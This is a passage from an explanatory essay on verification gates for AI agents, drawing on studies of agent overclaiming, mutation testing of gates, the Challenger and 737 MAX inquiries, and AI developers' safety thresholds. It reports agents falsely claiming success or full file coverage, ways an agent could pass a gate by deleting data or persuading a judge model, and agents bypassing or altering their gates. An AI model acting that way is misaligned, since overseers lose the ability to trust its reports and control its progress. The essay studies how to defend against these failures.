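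Owners also have to decide how to combine the verdicts. Anthropic lists three arrangements: every check must pass, a weighted score must reach a threshold, or a mixture of the two. IACDM's first gate is a mixture. It scores the agent's understanding of the problem on ten criteria worth 100 points, and requires at least 90 points and separate confirmation by a person. Two criteria are worth 15 points each, so a project that fails either of them cannot reach 90. But measurable success criteria are worth only 10 points, so a project that had none could still pass on the score alone. A weighted score suits qualities that can make up for one another. It would be a poor way to check the hospital's data, because good documentation can't compensate for a contaminated test set.

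If a program and a model judge must both accept the work, adding the judge cannot increase the rate of false passes. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove this without assuming anything about the judge's quality. The work that passes both checks is a subset of the work that passes the program, so the judge can only remove items from it. Suppose the program passes 10% of defective datasets and the judge passes 40% of those. Together they pass 4%. The cost is in false refusals. If the program refuses 2% of good datasets and the judge refuses 10% of the rest, the gate refuses

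1 − 0.98 × 0.90 = 11.8%

of good work. The same logic limits the damage if the agent's output contains text that persuades the judge to approve it, because the program's verdict does not change.

However, the guarantee is weaker than it looks if the program checks only that a report exists, because the judge is then the only protection against a bad report. Any bad report the judge misses will pass the gate. The judge also needs separate evidence to check the report against. In the experiment with faulty counts described earlier, a judging model without such evidence barely reduced the number of wrong answers.

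### Fixing the criteria before the work

Suppose the analysis finds that the new method identifies 1% more of the returning patients than the old score. If nobody set a threshold for success in advance, the hospital group can now decide that 1% is enough. If the plan had set a threshold of 5%, the same result would have been a failure.

Writing the criteria early also exposes disagreement while it is easy to resolve. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and reach different conclusions about unusual cases. It recommends tasks so clear that two experts, working separately, would give the same verdict. Evaluators can disagree even on questions that seem simple. Moreira had four evaluators decide which of the 1,100 faults found in the twelve projects were duplicates. One marked 71 pairs as the same fault and another marked 340. Agreement between any two evaluators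 ranged from 0.11 to 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. "The list contains no duplicates" would therefore be a bad exit criterion unless the owners also defined a duplicate.

The agent needs to know the criteria too. An audit of the Terminal-Bench problems found that some tests required a script at a particular location, even though the task description never specified that location, so an agent could do good work and still fail. Anthropic suggests preparing a reference solution that passes every check, which proves that the criteria can be met and that the verifier works.

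Fixed criteria can reject good solutions that nobody foresaw. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 once failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers the solution better for the customer, but the airline might disagree. If the owners decide that a criterion was wrong, they can issue a new version, record the reason and judge the work again. This keeps the change visible, unlike reinterpreting the old wording to fit the result.

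### Tests that pass without testing

Even a fresh result from an independent program is worthless if the program could never have found the fault. The twelve IACDM projects yielded a list of five ways in which tests fail to test. The hospital's data gate could suffer from all of them:

- **The test never reaches the criterion.** It looks for shared patients in a sample file where every patient has only one admission.
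- **The defect returns by another route.** The agent corrects the division, but a later step adds delayed records to the wrong set.
- **The condition cannot occur.** A check for missing patient numbers runs after another step has already filled every gap with an invented number.
- **The result is the same whether or not the assumption holds.** The two sets add up to the original number of admissions, which is true of a division by patient and of a division by admission.
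- **The test fails for an unrelated reason.** The disk is full, and the gate refuses a correct dataset.

The last of these produces false refusals. The other four produce passes that prove nothing.

The clearest real case was of the third kind. An agent had written a guard, which is code that should act when a certain condition stops being true. All 62 tests passed, even though the condition could never become false, because the program's data window, minimum sample and maximum queue length were all the same size. Similarly, a rule that withholds an average until there are 30 readings has no effect in a program that always supplies 30 at a time.

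Mutation testing exposed the fault. In this technique, a developer or a program deliberately introduces a small error into the code and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they would probably miss a real fault of the same kind. The clue here was that few tests depended on the guard. Disabling it made only two fail, whereas another mutation made 14 fail. A summary score would have hidden the problem, because the usual scoring counts a mutation as detected if even one test fails.

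The same technique can test a verifier if someone damages the work it examines. Bhardwaj and colleagues did this to gates they had already reviewed and released, and found 47 that could pass when the thing they were meant to check was missing. One gate for account books required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty book meets both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting all the transactions. The instructions forbade deletion, but no check enforced them. Reviewers easily miss this defect because each condition is sensible by itself. The repaired gate keeps a list of the original transaction numbers and requires that none disappear.

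A good score in mutation testing can also mislead. After the repairs, the gates accepted none of 209 damaged samples, because Bhardwaj and colleagues had used the same kinds of damage to repair them. When they damaged the work in new ways without changing the gates, the rate of false passes rose to 23.3%. It is therefore better if the person or model that invents the damage has not seen the verifier. For part of their test set, they gave models only the purpose of each task and had them invent the damage.

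### Exit criteria for the hospital's data

For the data phase, the plan has to include a rule for dividing patients, a random seed (the number that makes a random division repeatable), a list of permitted variables, and rules for cleaning and excluding records. With these specified, the exit criteria can be quite exact.

| Exit criterion | Evidence | Fault it would expose |
|---|---|---|
| The source file is the one that the hospital supplied | The controller compares its fingerprint with one taken before the run | The agent has changed the original records |
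| Every admission in the source file appears exactly once, in the training set, the test set or the list of exclusions | A program compares admission numbers | Lost, repeated or invented admissions |
| Every exclusion follows a rule in the plan | A program applies the rules to the source file | Removal of inconvenient patients |
| No patient appears in both sets | A program looks up each admission's patient number in the source file | A division by admission |
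| The division is the one in the plan | A program repeats it with the plan's seed | A division chosen to favour the new method |
| The sets contain only permitted variables, with values that match the source file or a cleaning rule | A program compares names and values | Information from after discharge; altered records |
| Each patient's outcome is correct | A program recalculates it from the dates, and a hospital analyst compares 50 random cases with the patients' notes | Errors in the calculation or in the source file |

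The second and third criteria replace a simpler rule that every admission must be in one of the two sets, which would have ruled out legitimate exclusions, such as patients who died in hospital and could not return. For the fourth criterion, the program takes patient numbers from the source file because the agent could have renumbered patients in its own files, deliberately or by accident, which would have hidden the overlap.

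Before the run, someone other than the verifier's author should prepare one correct dataset and several damaged ones, with at least one fault for each row. The gate should pass the correct dataset and refuse all the damaged ones. If it refuses the correct one, the agent could use up its retries on work that was already right.

The analyst's job is to catch faults that the programs would reproduce. If the hospital records a transfer between wards as a new admission, the source file will show a patient returning on the day of discharge. A program that recalculates the outcome from those dates will repeat the agent's mistake, but the analyst can see from the patient's notes that the patient never left.

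## Why should the gated agent not control its own gate?

The exit criteria for the hospital's data would give little protection if the agent decided whether its own data met them. A pass is useful only if bad work is less likely than good work to receive one. Let g be the share of submitted work that is good, a the probability that good work passes, and b the probability that bad work passes. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that work is good, given that it has passed, is

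g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

Suppose 70% of an agent's datasets are good. If the agent passes everything it produces, 70% of the passed datasets are good, so the owners learn nothing from the check. The same is true whenever the agent passes good and bad datasets at the same rate, even if it refuses some of its work. A separate verifier that passes 95% of good datasets and 10% of bad ones would raise the share of passed datasets that are good to 95.7%.

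### How much is an agent's own pass worth?

Some agents' reports of their own success are uninformative. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed public records from AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps. An agent finishes a task by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome, so Advani excluded them from the analysis. The other two sometimes reported failure, but they still wrote "success" in 75.8% of their failed runs that had a recorded status. The agents used models from the GPT-4o generation, which is now old.

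Newer agents' reports about their own work carry some information, but not much. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on five tasks that required them to review a whole collection of files. A file counted as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely. It claimed a full review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted it in 152.

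These counts allow a rough version of the Bayes calculation. Only 32% of all runs covered every file. Even if the agents had claimed a full review in all of them, only 366 of 775 such claims (47%) would have been true. If a gate also accepted reports that didn't mention gaps, only 37% of the accepted reports would have come from runs that covered every file.

Agents that made the false claims missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that covered every file. But the rates probably don't apply to ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the collections large and spread the evidence across files, partly because simpler tasks did not reliably produce the behaviour.

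### A false pass needs no bad intent

Suppose the hospital's agent believes that each admission is a separate case. It divides the file by admission and, when told to check for overlap, correctly confirms that no admission appears in both sets. The agent is sincere, but the misunderstanding that caused the defect also determined what it checked.

More reasoning does not necessarily make an agent better at judging its own work. On a customer-service benchmark, Advani found that Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, falsely claimed success in 79% of its failed runs. In its reasoning, the model often explained why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, so the reliability of an agent's own verdict can depend heavily on the model.

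Afoud and Wu met a similar problem when the small model in their pilot judged its own work. They argue that its agreement "conveys nothing" because the judge shares the agent's blind spots, which is too strong as a general rule, since even a poor judge may refuse bad work slightly more often than good work. The model's refusals were hardly more useful. It rejected all five plans it saw, typically because a plan could not guarantee what a later search would find, which no plan can do. Simple program checks produced eight of the pilot's nine corrections.

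Training may also push agents towards approving their own work. Smyth and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that graders may rate an honest account of partial work below a confident claim to have finished. An agent that claims to have finished an easy task usually has, but a long and tedious task takes much more effort to finish and no more effort to claim as finished. They also suggest that an agent that always completed its training tasks never had to learn the difference between finishing and claiming to finish.

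Some evidence supports the first explanation. Smyth and colleagues recount that OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews they either claimed full coverage or did not mention the gap.

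An agent's report can change while its work stays the same. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) withdrew agents' tools and reassigned responsibility for the task without advancing the work. False reports of completion rose in all nine model deployments tested, by 9.2 to 87.6 percentage points. Some agents may have meant only that they had nothing left to do, but a controller that read "completed" as "the dataset is ready" would still start the next phase.

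### Six powers over a gate

Control of a gate consists of six separate powers. An agent can take some part in each, as long as someone or something else has the final say.

| Power | What can go wrong if the agent holds it | What the agent can safely do |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the criteria | It picks conditions that its work already meets, or omits the one it has misunderstood | Propose criteria before the phase begins |
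| Supplying the evidence | It shows the files that look good and leaves out the rest | Hand over its files and logs, from which the verifier chooses |
| Judging | It approves the misunderstanding that caused the defect | Check its own work and refuse it |
| Recording the verdict | It enters a pass that no verifier gave | Read the record and keep its own notes elsewhere |
| Advancing | It starts the next phase after a refusal | Request the next phase |
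| Overriding | It treats every refusal as an exception | Explain why it thinks a refusal is wrong |

Under the third row, the agent can refuse its own work but not pass it. If the hospital's agent reports that some records are missing, the controller can send the data back without running the verifier. At worst, this is a false refusal, which wastes an attempt. The agents' 152 admissions in the file-review tasks would therefore have been useful to a gate, even though their claims of success were not.

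Taking away only some of the agent's powers over its gate may achieve little. IACDM's early tick-box gates took away the agent's power to advance but left it judging its own work. Even an excellent independent verifier cannot protect a project if the agent can edit the record of the verifier's verdicts.

StateGate does not let the agent judge its own work, record the result or advance itself to the next phase. The criteria for passing a gate are less secure because they depend partly on a language model's judgement, so the system tests each gate on deliberately damaged files. These tests expose what Huang and colleagues call "always-true gates", which pass everything, like an agent that always approves its own work.

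### The build that IACDM's author withdrew

Moreira distributes IACDM as extensions for several coding agents. Most of them rely on hooks, small programs that the coding environment runs at set moments whether or not the agent cooperates. One hook, for example, prevents the agent from finishing while the project's tests fail. GitHub Copilot offered no hooks at the time, so by Moreira's estimate most of the enforcement in the Copilot version had no effect.

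The Copilot version used the same phases, criteria and prompts as the other versions, but relied on the model to follow them. The model's output stated that it had met the criteria and completed the phases, and nothing outside the model could reject that claim. Moreira withdrew this version in May 2026 instead of offering it as a weaker product.

Moreira kept the version for models that run on the user's own computer, although it also lacked hooks and so could not observe the agent's work independently. A separate server controlled the phases and could still block the next one. Moreira concludes that hooks matter less than whether any mechanism outside the model can block the agent from proceeding.

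The conclusion is plausible, but the Copilot case is a single uncontrolled observation by the method's author. Moreira did not measure how often the model's announcements were false, or run the same projects with and without enforcement. The versions also worked with different agents, so enforcement was not the only thing that varied. In the account's favour, it reports a failure of the author's own product. Moreira has since proposed a proper test, which would compare an advisory gate with an enforced one while holding the phases, criteria and prompts constant, but nobody has run it.

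Advani's customer-service data also suggest that an agent should not control its own gate, though again without a controlled comparison. In the airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, it falsely claimed success in 45% and 48% of failures. In the telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state of the system, the rate was 3%. A second party who can check may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. But only the telecom tasks had such a customer, and they differed from the airline and retail tasks in other ways too.

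### Can models correct their own work?

Early research on self-correction was discouraging. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to improve their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. In 2024, Ryo Kamoi and colleagues argued that many favourable results came from impractical set-ups or unfair comparisons.

Newer results are more mixed. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without tools or outside information. Revision raised the models' average score on every benchmark. The gain depended on how easily a model could check an answer, as illustrated by the results for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

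| Task | Correct at first | Correct after revision | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic formulas | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 9.9% | 6.8% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Expert exam questions | 11.0% | 13.5% | 11.0% | 8.5% |

All percentages are of the full set of questions. In the logic task, the model had to find true or false values that satisfied a formula. Finding them is hard, but anyone can check a proposed solution by putting the values into the formula. On the multiple-choice puzzles, the model changed slightly more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

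These results contradict Moreira's claim that, without tools, a model's ability to verify meaning "is zero". They are weaker evidence that a model can run a gate. The revised answers used extra computing time, which might have improved them even without any real checking. A model can also improve its average score while remaining poor at telling which of its answers are still wrong, and a gate depends on making that distinction.

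Agents seem to be bad at judging their own success. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chances of success, and some predicted 77% but succeeded on only 22% of tasks. Forecasts that agents made before starting the work tended to separate successes from failures better than ordinary reviews afterwards, even though the agents knew less beforehand. The difference was not always statistically significant.

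The wording of the request matters. Kaddour and colleagues got the most realistic estimates when they told the agent to look for bugs. Moreira similarly recommends asking the agent where its code departs from the specification rather than whether the code is correct.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most models have a blind spot for errors in their own output. On one set of mathematics problems, errors from an outside source prompted 179.5% more of the words that tend to introduce a correction, such as "but" and "however", than the models' own errors did. On another set, the difference was 73.6%. The paper concludes that models have the ability to correct errors, but that their own errors often fail to activate it. This favours a verifier that receives the work as somebody else's, although a copy of the same model may still prefer its own kind of answer.

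Stronger models may have the same problem. According to the literature review in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), Li (2026) found that weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors than stronger models did, because the stronger models' remaining errors were deeper.

### Why agents should check their work anyway

Developers have good reasons to encourage agents to check their own work, especially with tools. When an agent runs a test, the result comes from the program rather than the agent's opinion of its code. The agent also still has the task details in its context, so it can fix a fault immediately without using one of the gate's retries.

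Agents sometimes devise good checks themselves. In Moreira's twelve later projects, they began using mutation testing without being told to, which exposed the guard that could never act. They also started running programs instead of only reading the code, and listing which test covered each part of the specification. Each practice appeared independently in three or four projects.

The hospital example illustrates what self-checking can add. Suppose again that 70% of the agent's datasets are good at first, and that its own checks repair half of the bad ones without damaging any good ones. If there is a gate, it passes 95% of good datasets and 10% of bad ones.

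| Arrangement | Share of datasets refused at the first attempt | Share of accepted datasets that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0% | 30% |
| Self-check only | 0% | 15% |
| Gate only | 30.5% | 4.3% |
| Self-check, then gate | 17.8% | 1.8% |

Self-checking reduces both the number of refusals and the number of bad datasets that get through, so it is well worth having. By itself, though, it leaves more than three times as many bad datasets among the accepted ones as the gate does. The last row may be optimistic because it assumes that the verifier catches 90% of the remaining faults. The agent will probably have repaired the obvious ones, and the rest may be harder to find.

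A tool does not remove the agent's conflict of interest if the agent controls how the tool is used. The agent still decides whether to run the test, which version of the work to test, what the result means and whether to report it. The first of these decisions can easily go wrong. Khan and Kumar K S found that about a quarter of editing episodes ended without any check after the last edit.

Agents may one day judge their own work so well that a separate verifier adds almost nothing. The owners could confirm this only by comparing the agent's verdicts with those of a verifier they already trusted. They would have to repeat the comparison whenever the model or type of work changed, because Advani's figures vary so much between models and tasks.

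For now, the hospital's agent should be free to compare the patient numbers at any time while it prepares the data. When it asks to move on, the controller should run the comparison again on its own copy of the files. This takes a few seconds and will catch the overlap even if the agent skipped its check, misread the result or changed the data afterwards.

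## What happens when an organisation controls its own gate?

Companies and public agencies, like AI agents, can hold power over their own gates. After two disasters, official inquiries used testimony and internal documents to establish which powers the party under review had held over its gate. Inquiries follow disasters, so they can't show how often such gates work well.

### Challenger and the burden of proof

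NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings should have sealed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had followed every formal step of its launch review.

The review had four levels. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, certified them in writing. The certificate went to the booster project's managers at NASA's Marshall centre, then to the manager of the whole shuttle programme, and finally to the head of space flight at headquarters.

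On the evening before Challenger's launch, forecasters expected a temperature of about 26°F (−3°C) at lift-off. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C). Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rings would seal too slowly, and the company advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, rejected their reasoning. His colleague George Hardy said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch against it.

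Thiokol then asked for five minutes to confer in private, and the discussion lasted about thirty. Two engineers kept objecting. A senior manager told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Lund and three other managers made the final decision, and Thiokol recommended the launch.

Lund later explained why he had changed his mind. In earlier reviews, Thiokol always had to show that the boosters were ready to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the engineers could not prove it.

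The two rules differ only when the evidence is inconclusive. The usual rule then stops the launch because nobody has proved that the booster is safe, while the reversed rule allows it because nobody has proved that the booster will fail. Thiokol's evidence that night was inconclusive. Boosters with damaged seals had returned safely before, so nobody could prove that the next one would fail. Reversing the rule had much the same effect as using a gate that fails open when its verifier breaks.

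Mulloy argued in his defence that NASA had no launch criterion for the temperature of the joint. He objected to inventing one on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing criteria. This is a fair objection to changing criteria once the work is done, but a missing criterion is not evidence of safety. On the morning of the launch, an ice inspection team measured about 8°F on part of the right booster and did not report this warning sign because no criterion covered surface temperatures.

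Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued that NASA should not launch in conditions colder than those for which every component had been qualified. That general rule would have closed the gap. A phase gate can similarly reject by default any work done under conditions its criteria do not cover.

### What the booster project controlled

Mulloy's project could also override a refusal. On a flight in 1985, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring by 0.171 inches, although engineers had predicted at most 0.070 inches. The project imposed a launch constraint, a formal finding that a problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Mulloy waived the constraint for six flights in a row. NASA's rules required the project to report launch constraints to the programme manager, but neither he nor the head of space flight knew about this one or the waivers.

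The project also controlled much of the evidence. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell the programme manager about the engineers' objections. Headquarters had the formal power to stop the launch, but it relied on papers that did not mention the O-ring problem. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. The commission made this judgement with hindsight, although the launch director also testified that he would have waited for 53°F.

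An independent safety office might have supplied the missing evidence, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had invited a safety representative to the discussion with Thiokol. At Marshall, the head of quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw shuttle hardware development. The chief engineer at NASA headquarters, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

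This understaffing may help explain why nobody noticed a simple pattern. In the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found one damaged or leaking O-ring in the type of joint that later failed. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, more than half of the missions had such a problem. Marshall's head of quality assurance said the trend was obvious once someone put the data together.

### Boeing's part in certifying the 737 MAX

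Boeing's own employees did part of the regulator's checking. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can carry passengers in it. In 2005 the agency reorganised its system of delegated checks and gave manufacturers more authority to do certification work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure noted in its preliminary findings of March 2020 that the people who do this work at Boeing, called authorised representatives, are Boeing employees.

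The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on only one.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the inquiry by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a conflict of interest that the FAA already knew about. In enforcement cases settled in 2015, the agency had found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA were representing Boeing instead. The settlement required the two most senior people in Boeing's delegated unit to stop advocating for the company.

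The conflict affected what the regulator learned. According to Business Jet Traveler, the inquiry found that an authorised representative raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including one about MCAS activating repeatedly, but did not pass them to the FAA. The concerns did not lead to adequate design changes. Boeing's staff therefore controlled some of the evidence and did some of the judging, while the FAA kept the formal power to approve the aircraft.

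Fines did little to offset the conflict. Boeing paid $12 million under the 2015 settlement and risked another $24 million if it broke the terms. Its gross profits from 2010 to 2015, when most of the violations occurred, exceeded $80 billion, so the initial payment was about 0.015% of that.

More independent checkers might still have missed the fault, because the criteria were narrow. Boeing certified the MAX as a variant of a model from 1967, so the review concentrated on the changes and the parts they affected. An international panel cited by the committee warned that such a review can miss how a small change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence that the regulations were at fault.

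The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report and examined no other manufacturer's use of delegation, so the report can't show that delegated checking generally fails. Certification was also not the only problem. Before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and regained control by switching off power to part of the tail. Their captain did not record this in the maintenance log, so the next crew did not know what had worked.

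### What does independent checking of software gain, and what does it cost?

Neither inquiry measured how much an independent checker would have improved the result. Page's *Methodology Evaluation* reports an experiment that tried to measure this for software. NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory added an independent team to two projects that produced ground software for satellites, and compared them with two similar earlier projects. The team checked the requirements and design, ran its own tests and reported every fault it found, but repaired none. Its work took 16% to 18% as much effort as the development.

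The team seems to have been good at finding faults in the requirements. Once programming had begun, the share of recorded errors that were requirements errors was 84% to 90% lower than in the earlier projects. The other results were disappointing.

| Measure | Earlier projects | Projects with a checking team |
|---|---|---|
| Design errors that involved several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
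| Errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Errors found after delivery | 3.4% and 5.3% | 5.0% and 6.9% |
| Effort to fix an error found after acceptance testing began (average error = 1) | 2.78 and 2.76 | 2.88 and 2.76 |

The first row gives shares of design errors, and the next two give shares of all errors. Page had hoped that the checking team would halve the share of errors found after acceptance testing began, but it fell by less than 30%. The finished programs were no better than the earlier ones, and the two checked projects cost about 85% more.

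Part of that difference arose because the two earlier projects were unusually cheap. Development alone on the checked projects cost about 30% more than the laboratory's average, though Page had expected dealing with the checkers to add 10%. The checkers also became another opponent for developers who already had strained relations with the customer, the analysts and the computer operators. The manager of both teams had twice as many complaints to handle.

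With two projects on each side, differences in difficulty could easily explain the results. One of the checked projects had more errors than one of the earlier projects even before acceptance testing, so it may have been harder. The laboratory was also trying the method for the first time, and Page admits to many mistakes. *A practical experience with independent verification and validation* also reports no overall benefit, but it appears to describe the same experiment, so it adds little independent support.

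Page still expected independent checking to pay for itself on larger projects. The laboratory's projects typically took about eight person-years. Page put the threshold at 10 to 12 person-years for ground software and 5 to 6 for flight software, which has to be more reliable. These figures are judgements from experience that the experiment did not test.

The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) is more favourable, arguing that the greatest value lies in constant feedback between checkers and developers, so the number of faults found is not the only measure of success. In Page's experiment, the same contact slowed the developers down, but it can still be worthwhile if the software is critical enough to justify the delay. Similarly, a NASA rule required independent checking only for certain categories of project, chosen partly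 by risk, and for other projects that senior officials selected.

### AI developers and their own thresholds

AI companies also run gates on themselves. They decide which dangerous abilities would require stronger safeguards, test their models for those abilities, and decide whether to continue training or release a model. Unless a law or an outside body intervenes, the company holds all six powers over its gate.

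Anthropic used one of these powers in February 2026, when it rewrote its own criteria. In its safety policy, the company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for this condition is that a pause by one company might merely let less careful rivals overtake it. But the pledge no longer binds the company when competition is closest, which is when the temptation to accept weak safeguards is probably strongest.

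In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

A company's decision to reject its own product is more credible than a decision to approve it, for the same reason that an agent's admission of failure is more useful than its claim of success. OpenAI had a commercial reason to release the model but decided not to. This shows that its gate can block a model, but not how many unsafe models it would let through. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and outsiders would need to see the test results to judge whether the problem was gone.

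OpenAI has also proposed that developers make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This puts the burden of proof back on the developer, who has to justify continuing, as in NASA's usual reviews. It would protect against a biased verdict only if the person judging the argument had no stake in the run continuing.

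In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to embed third-party evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Embedded evaluators could look for evidence that the company might not choose to send them. But they would only be advisers if the company could ignore their findings, and their independence would be doubtful if the company could remove the evaluators.

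On September 29, 2026, six technology companies signed an accord at the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), described it as self-policing. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Illinois has gone further by putting audits into law, which a company can't withdraw from as it could from a voluntary promise that became inconvenient. The Boeing case suggests that a useful audit law must also let auditors obtain the evidence themselves and set penalties large enough to matter to the company.

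### How far does the comparison with an agent hold?

The comparison between these organisations and AI projects is strongest on who supplies the evidence. NASA's senior managers could have stopped the Challenger launch, and the FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but both depended on information from the people whose work they were judging. An AI project has the same weakness if only the controller can start the next phase but the agent chooses which files the verifier sees.

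The comparison between these companies and AI agents is weaker for motives. Thiokol wanted to please a major customer, and Boeing was competing with Airbus for sales. An agent has no such commercial interest, but its training may have rewarded confident reports of success. That would be a different cause and might need a different remedy.

People also face consequences that an agent does not. McDonald warned his colleagues that he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Managers can lose their jobs, companies can lose customers, and courts can punish both. These threats did not prevent either disaster, but they probably prevent many smaller failures that no inquiry examines. If an agent passes bad work, the legal and commercial consequences fall on the people who built or used the agent.

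In an organisation, some people who disagree speak out. Engineers argued against the launch and later testified about it, and whistleblowers gave the House committee information about Boeing. An agent that works alone has no colleague to do this. If it considers a doubt while reasoning but leaves it out of its report, nobody else may know about it.

In other respects, an agent is easier to control. A controller can take the files directly instead of waiting for someone to send them, and can automatically report every waiver to the project's owners. Developers can also give the same agent hundreds of faulty datasets and count how often each gate stops it, whereas NASA could not repeat the night before the launch. Checking may also take less time and effort. Page's checkers had to read documents, deal with disputes and compete for computer time, but a program can compare the hospital's patient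 numbers in seconds.

The hospital group should still decide in advance where the burden of proof lies. If the verifier can't tell whether some records are transfers between wards, the experiment should wait until a hospital analyst has settled the question.

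## Can an agent get past its gate, and who may override it?

If the gate is just a sentence in the agent's instructions, the agent can ignore it and start the hospital's experiment without waiting for the analyst. If software enforces the gate but the agent can alter that software or its records, the gate works only as long as the agent doesn't tamper with them. A gate is much harder to pass without a verdict when its criteria, verdicts and permissions are all outside the agent's control. Even then, the gate can wrongly refuse good work, so somebody must be able to override the refusal.

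An *override* is an authorised, recorded decision to let work proceed even though it failed the gate. A *bypass* occurs when work proceeds with neither a valid verdict nor that authority. The work may be equally good either way, but after an override the owners can see who accepted the risk and why.

### Three levels of enforcement

| Type of gate | What holds the agent back | What the owners have to trust |
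|---|---|---|
| Written | An instruction in the prompt | That the agent follows the instruction |
| Alterable | Software whose code or records the agent can change | That the agent leaves them alone |
| Protected | Software, criteria and records that the agent cannot change | That the verifier judges correctly and the access limits hold |

Written gates can fail even when the agent has the right information. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) tested models on a 15-step purchasing project. A scripted user asked for steps out of order, cancelled some and mentioned others the model had already finished. The model had to carry out each permitted step once and decline the rest.

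Given only the conversation, the open model Qwen3-235B handled 38% of the projects correctly. An accurate checklist of finished and cancelled steps raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at every turn raised it to 84%. When software also rejected forbidden steps, the rate was 98%. In one logged project, the model repeated a step after its output stated that the checklist marked that step as done.

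The 98% measures the gate more than the agent, because a trivial program that attempts every requested step, with no memory of the project, scores 99% behind the same kind of gate. The advantage over direct instructions was also no longer statistically significant when the model reasoned before each turn, so better models may need this kind of enforcement less.

Enforcement did harm when the gate misjudged the situation. In another test, the right moment to act depended on a cue in ordinary text, and a smaller model did worse behind the gate than with the conversation alone. A gate can also only block actions, so it cannot make an agent do work that the agent has left out.

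A gate that the agent can alter is better than one that exists only as a written instruction, because the agent has to do something unusual to get past it. But such a gate, which Moreira calls "an instruction wearing the appearance of a lock", still depends on the agent's good faith.

To protect the hospital's data gate, the owners would let the agent read the exit criteria but not edit them. The controller would store the verdicts under a separate account, and only it would hold the credentials for starting the experiment. These are ordinary security measures, but a mistake in any of them can make the gate alterable without anyone noticing.

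### IACDM's twelve-project trial

The best-documented case of agents working around a gate comes from a trial that Moreira designed to test the critique phase of IACDM. In that phase, the agent examines a design through up to 19 "lenses", such as security, performance or ease of use, and Moreira wanted to know whether each lens finds faults that the others miss.

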